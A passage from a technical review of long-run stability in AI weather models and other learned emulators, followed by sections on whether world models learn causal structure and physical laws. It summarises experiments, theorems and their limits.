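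### Two-year runs of nine models

In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine weather models for two simulated years from 1 January 2021, which is 2,920 steps for a model with six-hour steps. The models ranged from 3.5 million to 4.7 billion parameters.

The study defined two kinds of failure numerically. A run blows up when the highest or lowest value anywhere on the globe starts to grow exponentially, which is detected when a straight line fitted to the logarithm of that value over 30 days explains more than 90% of the variation. A run loses its seasons when the energy in patterns more than 5,000 km wide differs from the real value by more than a set tolerance for at least 45 days in a row. The tolerance for each calendar day is the full range in ERA5 for that day between 1990 and 2019.

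The table covers up to nine variables per model, including temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at several heights.

| Model | Variables that blew up | First blow-up | Near-surface temperature lost its seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0 of 9 | none | no |
| SFNO | 0 of 9 | none | no |
| DLESyM | 0 of 2 | none | no |
| Pangu-Weather | 0 of 9 | none | day 181 |
| GraphCast | 9 of 9 | day 274 | day 228 |
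| GenCast | 6 of 9 | day 71 | day 96 |
| AIFS | 3 of 9 | day 16 | day 599 |
| FuXi | 6 of 7 | day 10 | day 185 |
| FourCastNet | 4 of 4 | day 8 | day 60 |

All of FourCastNet's variables had blown up by day 9, while GraphCast's blew up one after another between days 274 and 470. Pangu-Weather never blew up, but it settled into a single global state that no longer changed with the seasons.

A model can blow up and still keep its seasonal cycle. Near-surface temperature in AIFS blew up on day 41 but kept its broad seasonal pattern until day 599, because the runaway values covered only small areas. The only weak point in Aurora and SFNO was humidity at the 100 hPa pressure level, about 16 km up. In repeat runs from five start times, humidity at that level lost its seasonal cycle after an average of about 10 months in Aurora and 13 in SFNO.

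### Removing noise or amplifying it

The stable models and those that blow up differ most clearly in patterns less than 250 km across. For temperature at 500 hPa, these patterns had 0.3 times as much energy as in ERA5 at the end of Aurora's run, and 80 times as much in GraphCast just before it blew up. GraphCast and AIFS first build up too much energy at small scales, and the excess then spreads to larger ones. The stable models tend to blur small patterns instead, and most of that blur is already present in a single prediction.

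Lehmann and colleagues tested this by adding random noise, as large as each variable's normal variation, to the starting fields and comparing the result with a run from clean fields. The gap between the two runs grew exponentially from early on in GraphCast but levelled off in Aurora, SFNO and Pangu-Weather. Aurora and SFNO turned the noisy fields into realistic weather, whereas Pangu-Weather removed the noise but ended in an unrealistic state. When started from a picture of a cat, Aurora produced realistic weather within about 50 steps, or 12 days. With noise ten times stronger, the gap grew rapidly in SFNO but still levelled off in Aurora.

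During the first ten days, the gap between the two runs shrank as the noise disappeared, then widened as the runs developed different weather. In the error recursion, such a model shrinks small-scale differences but lets large-scale ones grow, so it can be stable without being a contraction. The link between removing noise and remaining stable is imperfect, since DLESyM amplified the noise quickly and still never blew up.

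Much of the seasonal cycle in these runs comes from the date given to the model. Lehmann and colleagues started Aurora and AIFS with the weather of 1 January but entered the date as 1 June. Within days, both models had moved to June conditions. When the date stayed fixed throughout the run, the seasons disappeared. Pangu-Weather has no date input, which probably explains why it lost its seasonal cycle.

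A model that always returns to plausible weather might just be replaying its training data. To check this, Lehmann and colleagues started five Aurora runs from pure noise. At the surface, the runs differed from each other about as much as real states do, but higher up they differed only about a third as much. They also compared each state in one-year runs of Aurora and SFNO with its two closest matches in the training data from the same time of year. A copied state would be much closer to its closest match than to the second closest, but the two distances were nearly equal all year. This rules out copying of whole global states but is weaker evidence against copying of regional patterns, which a global distance could miss.

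### What a stable model can do without

To find out what makes Aurora stable, Lehmann and colleagues trained smaller versions of it, with 113 million parameters, and changed one feature at a time. They varied the attention windows and the normalisation method, cut the number of atmospheric levels from 13 to 3, and left out the maps of land, soil and terrain. Every version remained stable. The version without the date input and a version with only 21 million parameters both settled into a state without seasons.

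Stability did not depend on resolution or step length either. Versions with grid spacings of 0.25 and 1.5 degrees and steps of 6 and 24 hours all ran for four years without blowing up. The two with 24-hour steps reproduced the seasons accurately throughout, but near-surface temperature in the 6-hour versions drifted out of range after 381 days on the fine grid and 244 days on the coarse one. Accuracy over a single step only moderately predicted the accuracy of the seasonal cycle.

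None of the changes made the model blow up, so the experiments show which features Aurora doesn't need to stay stable, but not which one keeps it stable. Architecture alone is unlikely to be the explanation, since Aurora and FuXi are both built on a 3D Swin transformer, yet FuXi's variables began to blow up on day 10.

Other kinds of network have run for much longer. ACE2, which has the same type of architecture as SFNO, has run for 1,000 simulated years, or almost 1.5 million six-hour steps. NeuralGCM combines physical equations for large-scale flow with a network for smaller processes. It completed 40-year simulations from only 22 of 37 starting states, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a model is stable.

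Some of these models also receive observed data as they run. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models, including versions of ACE2 and NeuralGCM, over 1979 to 2024. All of them received observed sea-surface temperatures as input. Version 2.1 of ACE2, for example, overwrites its own surface temperature with the observed value wherever a grid cell is mostly ocean. This keeps part of the state correct even if the rest drifts, much as observations correct a robot's world model. The AI models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional physical model, although some underestimated the warming trend.

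### Spectral bias as cause and as protection

An earlier explanation traced all such failures to one cause. Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, blamed spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn large patterns well and small ones badly. They illustrated it with a network that has one input and one hidden layer. Let k be the wavenumber, which is higher for smaller patterns, and A(k) the network's remaining error at that wavenumber. The training signal that reaches a hidden unit with weight w is then roughly proportional to

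A(k) · e^(−πk/(2|w|))

With w = 10, the exponential factor is about 0.46 at k = 5 and 0.0004 at k = 50, so the same error produces a training signal more than a thousand times weaker for the smaller pattern. In turbulent flow, A(k) is also small at high wavenumbers because small patterns carry little energy. Training therefore almost stops before the network has learned these patterns. During a rollout, the small-scale errors interact with the larger flow and eventually corrupt it.

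Chattopadhyay and colleagues called spectral bias the universal cause of instability. In their own tests, however, GraphCast became unstable while its spectral bias stayed constant, and they suggested that another mechanism might be responsible. In the nine-model comparison, Aurora also has this bias, with too little energy at small scales, but does not blow up.

Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined 29 models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*. Networks that predicted the next state directly typically had Jacobians with eigenvalues well above 1 in magnitude, so errors grew quickly. Other networks predicted a rate of change, which a standard numerical method converted to the next state. For these, the Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a small correction, and its eigenvalues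 stayed close to 1.

That correction was only about 0.001 in the learned models. Ainslie and colleagues attribute its small size to the smoothness of the learned rate of change at small scales, which also produces spectral bias. The real equation damps its smallest waves so strongly that the simplest integration method, with the same time step, would multiply them by about −1,070 at each step and blow up at once. A network's failure to learn small scales can therefore make a rollout more stable as well as less accurate.

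### Correcting small scales during the run

Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed a remedy with three parts. The first is a spectral penalty, a term in the training loss that penalizes any difference between the predicted and true strength of small patterns. The second is a fourth-order Runge–Kutta integrator, which evaluates the network four times per step and combines the results to slow the growth of errors. Third, every two simulated days during the rollout, the algorithm adjusts the network's last two layers until the strength of the small patterns again matches the average in the training data. A second network, corrected in the same way, reconstructs the small patterns from the large ones.

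They tested the parts separately on a two-layer model of mid-latitude winds. The spectral penalty alone gave the right small scales after one step but made errors grow faster than in the original network. This fits the idea that too-smooth predictions had been damping those errors. With the penalty and the integrator together, the error stayed stable for about 30 days but became unphysically large by day 60. Only the complete method was stable, and it ran for 300,000 days, more than 800 years, with accurate averages and variability. It also ran for ten years on ERA5, with three variables, a coarse grid and no seasonal cycle. The correction assumes that the strength of small patterns never changes, which would be a problem for modeling a changing climate.

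Pedersen, Zanna and Bruna (2025), in *Thermalizer*, left the weather-type model, or emulator, untouched and added a separate diffusion model. They trained it on snapshots of the real system with known amounts of added noise, so that it learned both to estimate the amount of noise in a state and to remove it. The combined system repeats the following steps:

1. The emulator predicts the next state.
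2. The diffusion model estimates how noisy that state looks.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the state goes back to the emulator unchanged.
4. Otherwise the algorithm adds random noise of the estimated strength, removes noise in small steps down to a chosen minimum, and passes on the result.

Adding noise to a state that already contains errors makes the errors look more like the noise that the diffusion model can remove. Removing that noise moves the state back towards the invariant measure. Pedersen and colleagues show that, with a perfect denoiser and the best noise level, the correction can't move the distribution of states further from the real one. This is because two distributions never become easier to tell apart when both go through the same random procedure.

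In tests on two simulated turbulent flows, most of the uncorrected emulators became unstable within a few thousand steps, while all the corrected runs lasted 10,000, and further runs reached 100,000. For one emulator, about 140 denoising steps were enough to stabilise a 10,000-step run. The noise check takes more computation, because it runs at every step and needs 60% as much as the emulator's own prediction. The flow also kept its normal rate of change from step to step, so the corrections caused little visible disruption.

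The corrected runs follow the real trajectory for only a few hundred steps, and after that they only resemble the system's typical behaviour. In one of the two flows, even that resemblance was incomplete, with too little kinetic energy after 100,000 steps. The thresholds have to be found separately for each emulator, and the method assumes a fixed invariant measure, so it does not yet handle seasons.

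### A limit on energy built into the model

Neither remedy guarantees that a particular rollout will remain bounded. Massy, Shamekh and colleagues (2026), in *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems*, built such a guarantee into the network. Their emulator produces each new state through a short random process, which starts from the current state and runs for one unit of internal time. At each moment, the average direction of movement is

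b = F + Ax + Dx + Sx

Here x is the state in that process, and its energy is ‖x‖², the sum of the squares of its variables. F is a forcing term of limited size, which can add energy. A and S can move energy between variables but cannot add any. D removes energy at a rate of at least γ, a positive constant. The network learns all four terms from data, but its structure ensures that they have these properties.

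The guarantee follows from an energy budget. Let e be the average energy, F_max the largest possible size of the push, m the number of variables and σ the largest noise strength. The push adds energy at a rate of at most 2‖x‖F_max, which is never more than γ‖x‖² + F_max²/γ. The D term removes at least 2γ‖x‖², and the noise adds at most mσ². Together these give

rate of change of e ≤ −γe + F_max²/γ + mσ²

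Massy and colleagues define V = 1 + ‖x‖². Following the inequality over one unit of internal time gives a Foster–Lyapunov condition, a standard tool for proving that random processes are stable:

E[V next] ≤ aV + c

where E[ ] means the average over the noise, a = e^(−γ), and c = (1 − a)(1 + F_max²/γ² + mσ²/γ). Since γ is positive, a is below 1. Averaging again at each later step gives

E[V after n steps] ≤ aⁿV₀ + c(1 + a + … + aⁿ⁻¹) ≤ aⁿV₀ + c/(1 − a)

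The first term shrinks toward zero, and the second is a constant upper bound. With γ = 1, a is about 0.37. If c is 10 and the run starts at V = 1,000, the upper bound on the average falls to 378, 149 and 65 over the next three steps and approaches 15.8.

The condition is weaker than contraction. It brings states with very high energy back to lower energy but lets nearby states separate, so the model can still be chaotic. Massy and colleagues also prove that if the noise never vanishes completely, the emulator has exactly one invariant measure and approaches it from every starting state. The same holds under a constant outside force of any strength.

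The guarantee prevents a blow-up, but it doesn't make the invariant measure correct, so realistic behaviour has to come from training. The ceiling on energy can also be very high. In the paper's tests on Lorenz-96 with 40 variables, the network limited the push to 1,000 per variable, which puts the ceiling at about 40 million. The real system's average energy is only about 2,000.

In those tests, Massy and colleagues ran each emulator for a million steps. The forced-dissipative emulator reproduced the real distribution, while an unconstrained version eventually diverged. They also tried a simpler safeguard on the unconstrained network, rescaling every state to the average energy of the training data. The rescaled network was stable and had the right distribution, but it responded incorrectly to a strong outside force, because such a force changes the energy and the rescaling cancels that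 change.

A harder test had 36 slow variables and 360 fast ones, and the emulators received only the slow ones. Massy and colleagues compared their forced-dissipative emulator with diffusion models of various sizes. The smallest diffusion models diverged without any outside force, and somewhat larger ones diverged when a force acted on them. The largest, with about 490,000 parameters, was also unstable, although it had the lowest validation error of them all. The forced-dissipative emulator was stable at every size and responded accurately to a steady force. Under an oscillating force, it followed the average response well, but its estimate of the variance became less accurate with time.

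The proof covers the continuous random process, but a computer has to run it in finite steps. The matrix calculations also take a lot of computation when there are many variables. Massy and colleagues therefore recommend the method for compact latent states, and they have not yet tested it on a weather model.

### Stable but too smooth

A bounded run can look realistic on any given day and still have the wrong climate. Chattopadhyay and colleagues averaged ten-year runs of FourCastNetv2, which uses the SFNO architecture, and of Pangu-Weather. FourCastNetv2 had unrealistic average winds and pressure patterns near the poles, and Pangu-Weather had strong average winds near the equator, where the real average is close to zero. This is consistent with SFNO's good result in the two-year comparison, which measured the strength of broad patterns, not their average position.

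Extremes can also be too mild. Lehmann and colleagues compared hot spells in long runs of Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM with those in ERA5 over four years. The models usually produced fewer hot spells than ERA5 (0.7 to 1.1 times as many), and those in Aurora and DLESyM were too cool.

### The missing butterfly effect

Stable weather models can also be too insensitive to very small disturbances. In a simple chaotic system such as the logistic map, all small errors grow at the same average rate, but in the atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest because quick processes such as thunderstorms amplify them. Each improvement in the starting measurement therefore extends the forecast horizon by less than the last, and the horizon is finite even with a nearly perfect measurement. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, and physical simulations reproduce it.

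Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that tiny errors grew no faster than larger ones in AI weather models trained on ordinary data. The models were still chaotic, since their errors did grow. They trace the missing rapid growth to coarse-graining, the loss of small or fast processes from the training data. They trained 12 networks with the same design on a version of Lorenz-96 with 8 slow and 256 fast variables. In networks that received all the variables at short time steps, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the real system. In a network that received only the slow variables at long time steps, they did not, and the largest Lyapunov exponent was about eight times too small. Yet this network's forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times more accurate.

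Pangu-Weather, which consists of separate networks with different time steps, shows the same trade-off. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, and tiny errors grew slowly. With one-hour steps, tiny errors grew much faster, but the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had found that the one-hour version blows up in long runs, while the 6-hour and 24-hour versions do not.

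The one-hour version makes 24 times as many predictions per day, which complicates these comparisons because it has more chances to add errors. It also produced too much variation at the smallest scales, so some of its rapid growth may be artificial. However, in the Lorenz-96 results, networks that received only the slow variables still lacked the butterfly effect at the shortest time step, so taking more steps is not enough to produce it.

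Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past from the present. Friction and mixing erase information, so a physical simulation of the atmosphere quickly becomes unstable when run backwards. A network trained on ERA5 still gave useful predictions 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The learned system therefore loses much less information than the real atmosphere. In Lorenz-96, backward prediction failed when the training data included all the variables at short time steps.

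Models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts do not clearly solve the problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran 50 five-day forecasts with each of four such models, all starting from one date in June 2021. In every model, uncertainty moved from smaller to larger scales, as it should. At scales of about 400 km, however, forecasts from the version of NeuralGCM tested began with less than a tenth of the expected spread, which then shrank for several hours instead of growing quickly. The other three models had about the full spread at that scale from the first step, so the test could not show whether they would amplify a much smaller disturbance.

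A model can have realistic small-scale energy without having the right dynamics. In the same experiment, those three models had about the right amount of energy at each scale but did not reproduce the transfer of energy from small scales to large ones. NeuralGCM reproduced the transfer but had too little energy at intermediate scales.

Insensitivity to tiny disturbances is an advantage when forecasting large weather patterns a week ahead. It is more of a concern when forecasters use the spread of many runs to estimate uncertainty, or when climate researchers study how the atmosphere would respond to a new influence. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest representing the missing processes through memory of earlier states or random noise. Massy and colleagues' results give some support to using noise. Their emulator received none of the 360 fast variables and represented the effect of those variables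 as noise, yet its average response to a steady outside force was accurate.

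## What compression keeps: regularities, laws and causes

The Lorenz-96 network that received only the slow variables made better forecasts but failed to reproduce the butterfly effect. Compressing an observation into a latent state involves a similar trade-off. Training favours keeping the information that improves predictions on the training data. Much of what the encoder drops is irrelevant, and dropping it prevents changes in it from affecting the model. Problems arise when the encoder also drops distinctions that made no difference in training but matter later.

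### Blocks whose colour predicted their weight

Suppose a factory paints its 1 kg blocks red and its 3 kg blocks blue, and a robot gives every block the same push. A block's speed in m/s is 3 divided by its mass in kg, so red blocks move at 3 m/s and blue ones at 1 m/s. If the encoder drops shadows and the colour of the table, changes in either don't affect the predictions. The Push-T models that failed on a recoloured canvas had evidently kept too much of the background.

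Let c be the weight that a block's colour suggests, and w the weight that the robot infers from how the block moved earlier. An encoder with room for only one number could keep

z = a·c + (1 − a)·w

for any a between 0 and 1. In the factory c and w always agree, so the predicted speed, 3/z, is right for every a, and no test on factory data can tell these encoders apart. Then someone paints a 3 kg block red. Its true speed is still 1 m/s, but the model predicts 1 m/s if a is 0, 1.5 m/s if a is 0.5 and 3 m/s if a is 1. With a = 0.5, a heavy red block and a light blue one both give z = 2, although one moves three times as fast as the other. No predictor that receives only z can get both right, so the encoder itself has to change.

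Training can favour the wrong encoder. Colour is visible in a single image, whereas an estimate of weight from movement is noisy. Suppose half the blocks are heavy and the estimate from movement is typically off by 0.5 kg. Because colour predicts weight perfectly in the training data, the best linear estimate uses colour alone, and it gives the repainted block a weight of 1 kg. If one training block in ten has the wrong colour for its weight, the best estimate relies more on movement than on colour and gives the same block a weight of about 2.3 kg. These few exceptions improve the estimate for the repainted block more than any number of extra blocks that follow the rule.

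### Random and systematic errors in the latent state

Even an encoder that keeps the right variables records them with some error. Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, describe this error with a stochastic differential equation, which combines a steady movement with random jolts:

dz = (q + εσ)dt + (q̄ + εσ̄)dB

Here q and q̄ describe the latent state without error, dB is random noise, and ε sets the size of the error. The term σ is the error's drift, or its average effect in some direction, and σ̄ is its random part.

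A one-variable approximation shows why drift matters. If L is the training loss and e a small error in the latent state x, then

L(x + e) ≈ L(x) + L′(x)·e + ½L″(x)·e²

If e averages zero and has typical size s, the average loss rises by ½L″s². Training can reduce this increase by finding a solution where the loss curves less, so the error acts as regularisation and favours models that are less sensitive to disturbances. If e averages b instead, the extra loss includes L′b, which can have either sign and can push training in the wrong direction. Errors with a consistent bias also add up faster. Over 100 steps that neither shrink nor enlarge old errors, independent random errors of 0.01 typically add up to 0.1, while errors of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 1.

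The full theorem has further terms with no fixed sign, and its curvature term is guaranteed to act as a penalty only if the loss is convex (curves upwards everywhere). Random error can therefore regularise a model but does not always do so. The experiments hardly test this benefit. Fang and colleagues report that agents coped best with altered images after training with medium batch sizes, but batch size changes the error in the training signal, not in the latent state. The zero-drift noise they added directly to the encoder was clearly too strong to help, since it cut an ordinary agent's reward for controlling a simulated two-legged walker from about 967 to 43.

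The evidence for their remedy is better. They added a penalty on the size of the model's Jacobian, which limits how far any latent error can spread. With it, the walker's reward was 966 under the same noise and 912 under noise with drift, where the ordinary agent's was 495. When gravity fell from 9.8 to 2, the reward was 679 with the penalty and 381 without it. But a four-legged body did worse with the penalty at a gravity of 6 (753 against 875). The penalty also cannot separate merged variables, so a model can be insensitive to small disturbances and still predict that a red block is light.

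### What an agent needs to cope with every shift

Telling colour and weight apart requires knowledge of causes. A causal model has a diagram, in which arrows run from each cause to its direct effects, and gives the probability of each variable given its direct causes. In the factory, the arrow runs from weight to colour because the painters choose the paint by weight, so repainting a block does not change its weight. A model with the arrow reversed fits the same records equally well but implies that painting a block red makes it lighter.

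Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent needs a causal model to do well under a large enough set of shifts. In their setting, the environment has finitely many variables, each with finitely many values. The agent makes one decision and receives a utility. Its regret is the best possible expected utility minus its own. A shift is an intervention that changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as fixing its value, or a random choice among such interventions. Hiding an observation from the agent also counts as a shift. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no practice under it.

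The proof makes two main assumptions. The decision must not affect the variables that determine the utility, and the best decision must depend on how the environment's variables are distributed, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn. Suppose that under every such shift

agent's expected utility ≥ best expected utility − δ

Then the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the utility. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model may omit some weak arrows. At δ = 0 the model is exact. The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions require finely tuned probabilities. One exception is an environment where a variable changes how much the utility varies but never its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find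 decisions with low regret.

The proof recovers the causal model by finding where the agent changes its mind. Suppose a quarter of the factory's blocks are heavy, and the robot has to choose a gentle or a hard push without seeing the block. It scores 1 for pushing a light block gently or a heavy block hard, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that a block is heavy after someone paints it red. Now set up a lottery. With probability q, someone takes a random block and paints it red. Otherwise, someone makes the block heavy. The expected scores are

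gentle push: q(1 − p)

hard push: qp + (1 − q)

They are equal at q = 1/(2(1 − p)). If the robot switches from hard to gentle at q = 2/3, an observer who knows the scoring rule can work out that p = 1/4, so red paint has not changed the share of heavy blocks.

A robot that took red to mean light would act as if p were 0 and switch at q = 1/2. At q = 0.6 it would push gently and score 0.45 on average instead of 0.55. If someone painted every block blue, it would push hard and score 0.25 instead of 0.75. A regret limit of 0.05 rules this robot out, because the switch then has to fall between q = 0.63 and q = 0.70, which puts p between 0.21 and 0.29. The general algorithm repeats this with other interventions until it has found how each variable responds to every other. Richens and Everitt tested it on 1,000 random simulated environments with two hidden variables, and the recovered diagrams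 and probabilities became less accurate as the agents' regret rose.

The theorem requires robustness to interventions on every relevant variable, which no real system has shown. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would imply some causal knowledge but not a complete model. As stated, the theorem does not cover most robots, because their actions change the state that determines their later reward. Richens and Everitt think they can remove this restriction. The theorem also does not cover selection effects or the arrival of new variables.

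The result is also about information. It does not identify a component inside the agent that works like a causal diagram, or guarantee that training can produce a robust agent. In the factory, records of colour and weight alone cannot determine the direction of causation between them, so no learning method could be reliable after repainting without other evidence or assumptions.

### New goals need less than new environments

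Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The agent sees the full state, the number of states is finite, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

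√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method again relies on choices. An observer offers the agent two incompatible ways to succeed, such as getting an outcome at most k times in a series of attempts or getting it more than k times. The agent's choice shows which is more likely. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals with 51 subgoals and 0.03 for goals with 501. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the maximum error with 51 subgoals is 0.02, twice the event's probability, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need such a model.

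The theorem requires competence on all goals up to a given length, but the experiments suggest this is stricter than necessary. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals of every length. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent needs different knowledge under each of the two theorems. Richens and colleagues note that the probabilities of moving between states usually do not determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. A robot could learn to sort, stack and deliver every block in the factory without knowing whether paint affects weight, but it would need to know this once someone started repainting the blocks. Coping with new environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, so a wide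 range of skills is weak evidence that an agent will withstand a shift in its environment.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Neither theorem establishes what a particular network learns from prediction alone. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained one with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

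They then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small amount of data, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. For a comparison network that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

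The comparison network had an advantage. The force on a light planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly depends on that mass, so the mass is hard to infer from positions alone. This cannot be the whole explanation, because each planet's mass is constant. The direction of the force and the way it changes along the orbit therefore depend only on position, and the other network got these wrong in our solar system too.

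The force test is one case of a more general method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the data. The probe fine-tunes a model on many small invented datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state, then examines its answers for new inputs. The model should give the same answer for inputs with the same state, and usually different answers for inputs with different states.

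The probe found merged states in networks that had learned from 20 million games of Othello to predict the next move. Their top prediction was legal about 90% of the time. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer without any earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tasks, so learning to predict moves had made different boards harder to tell apart. All five types of network tested were more likely to give different boards the same answer if the boards allowed the same next moves. Networks with better scores also did better on new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more pieces.

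Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different moves later, so a network that completely discarded the difference would soon make mistakes. Richens and Everitt cite earlier research in which an Othello network contained a readable representation of the board. When the researchers edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards that could not occur in training. The two findings are compatible if a network holds information about the board but fine-tuning on a little data does not use it.

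### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit result to the format of the inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol. At the start of training, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as distant ones, so the network had to learn the geometry of space from scratch, and it learned it only roughly. The best linear readout of a bin's position from the trained network's internal representation had an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

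In smaller tests on sine waves, the error of this readout followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33/D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes a little more than twice the data to keep the map equally good. Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had tried them and found that they worked worse. Liu and colleagues found out why. Errors built up during rollouts, until some of the planets fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the input positions during training fixed this, and continuous coordinates then gave better predictions than bins at every data size.

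Even so, the network did not learn about forces until Liu and colleagues also limited how much of the past it received. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only the last two positions in an orbit can predict the next one by assuming constant velocity, but to do better it has to compute the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and predict the next position along it, as Kepler did. A linear readout recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 from the two-position network and about 0.9 from the 100-position network. It recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9 from the two-position network and about 0.998 from the 100-position network.

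The ellipse-fitting network, which takes 100 positions as input, predicted orbits more accurately than the force-based one, which takes two. Liu and colleagues suggest that the force-based network would adapt better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Their suggestion seems plausible for a planet knocked off course, since the force-based network's input would come entirely from the new orbit after two steps, while the other network's input would mix the old and new orbits for up to 100 steps. But the force-based network would not adapt to a heavier sun. Every orbit in the dataset had the same central mass, and two positions cannot reveal a different one, so the network would keep applying the old strength of gravity. It has learned a constant of its training data, just as the block encoder learned the link between colour and weight.

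The experiment shows that input format and memory length affect which quantities are easy to read from a network. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their networks on new tasks, so the experiment does not overturn the results of the inductive bias probe.

### Walking on slippery ground

Friction can be a hidden constant of this kind. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) tested a two-legged walker controlled by DreamerV3, a widely used system that trains a policy on rollouts of its own world model. They varied friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times the normal value. The policy's reward fell from about 650 at normal friction to about 200 at the lowest.

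They then compared rollouts of the world model with those of the physics simulator. At each step, they predicted the next height of the walker's body by assuming constant velocity, and measured how far the rollout departed from that prediction. Over 64 steps, or 1.6 seconds, a tenfold drop in friction raised the average squared departure by about 66% in the simulator. It caused no detectable change in the world model (95% confidence interval −17% to +25%). Two further training runs gave the same result. The model did respond to noise in the joint sensors.

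These models were trained only with normal friction, so they could not learn the effects of changing it. Schäfer and colleagues trained another model with friction that changed from episode to episode, and its rollouts were just as flat. This is stronger evidence, but each rollout started from only five observations, which cover an eighth of a second and less than one stride. Those observations may not yet have contained any sign that the ground was slippery. The policy trained with this model earned a reward of about 930 across the whole range of friction, so rollouts that look flat on this measure do not prevent good control.

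In the test, friction had no visible effect on the body's vertical movement in one system. This flat response only partly supports the paper's conclusion that current world models extend motion without representing the forces behind it. The model was not simply extending the motion in a straight line, because its rollouts departed from constant velocity about 30 times as much as the simulator's did. The test does not show what rule the model did follow.

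### Memorised or recovered dynamics

A model could also predict well by recalling similar situations from its training data. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, tested for this with TD-MPC2, a world model that predicts latent states without reconstructing observations. They trained 35 versions on a swinging pendulum, five runs at each of seven settings. They compared these mainly with a memoriser, which finds the most similar stored state, returns the state that followed it, and repeats the process from there. A perfect predicted path scores 1, and predicting no movement scores 0.

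After ten steps, the world model scored 0.58 in its standard setting, compared with 0.28 for the memoriser, and it was significantly better than the memoriser in six of the seven settings. After five steps it was significantly better in only two, because the memoriser also did well. By 25 steps, the world model did no better than a prediction of no movement. The score ignores timing, so a model that predicts the right path at the wrong speed can still score well.

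The second test changed the latent state and compared the effect on the rollout with the effect of the corresponding change in the simulator. In the standard setting, the relative error was 1.00 after five steps, 1.61 after ten and 2.09 after 25. A model that ignored the change would score 1, so at ten and 25 steps the predicted response was less accurate than predicting no response. Francisco and colleagues made these changes at unusually high swing speeds, outside the training data, and used a linear map to translate latent states into observations. The model may handle familiar states better, or represent the pendulum in a way that the map does not capture. The two tests still show that beating a memoriser does not guarantee a correct response to an intervention.

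### How far one system can support a general claim

As a counterexample, the orbit transformer is enough to show that nearly perfect prediction does not ensure that a network will apply the underlying law to a new task. Showing that networks trained on prediction never learn laws would require evidence from many architectures, kinds of data and tests. When Liu and colleagues changed the input format and the context length, a readable force appeared in the same type of network. The Othello results also depend on the test, since one method detects the board inside a network and another shows that the network makes little use of it.

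Repeated training runs show that a result isn't an accident of one checkpoint, a saved set of trained weights. Schäfer and colleagues' three runs do this for the walker, but they share a body, a task and an algorithm, so they are weak evidence about four-legged robots or video models. The pendulum is simpler still, and a model's failure on it is informative mainly because the true equations are known exactly. All these systems are also small compared with current commercial models. A larger model could separate variables that always moved together here only if they varied separately in its training data.

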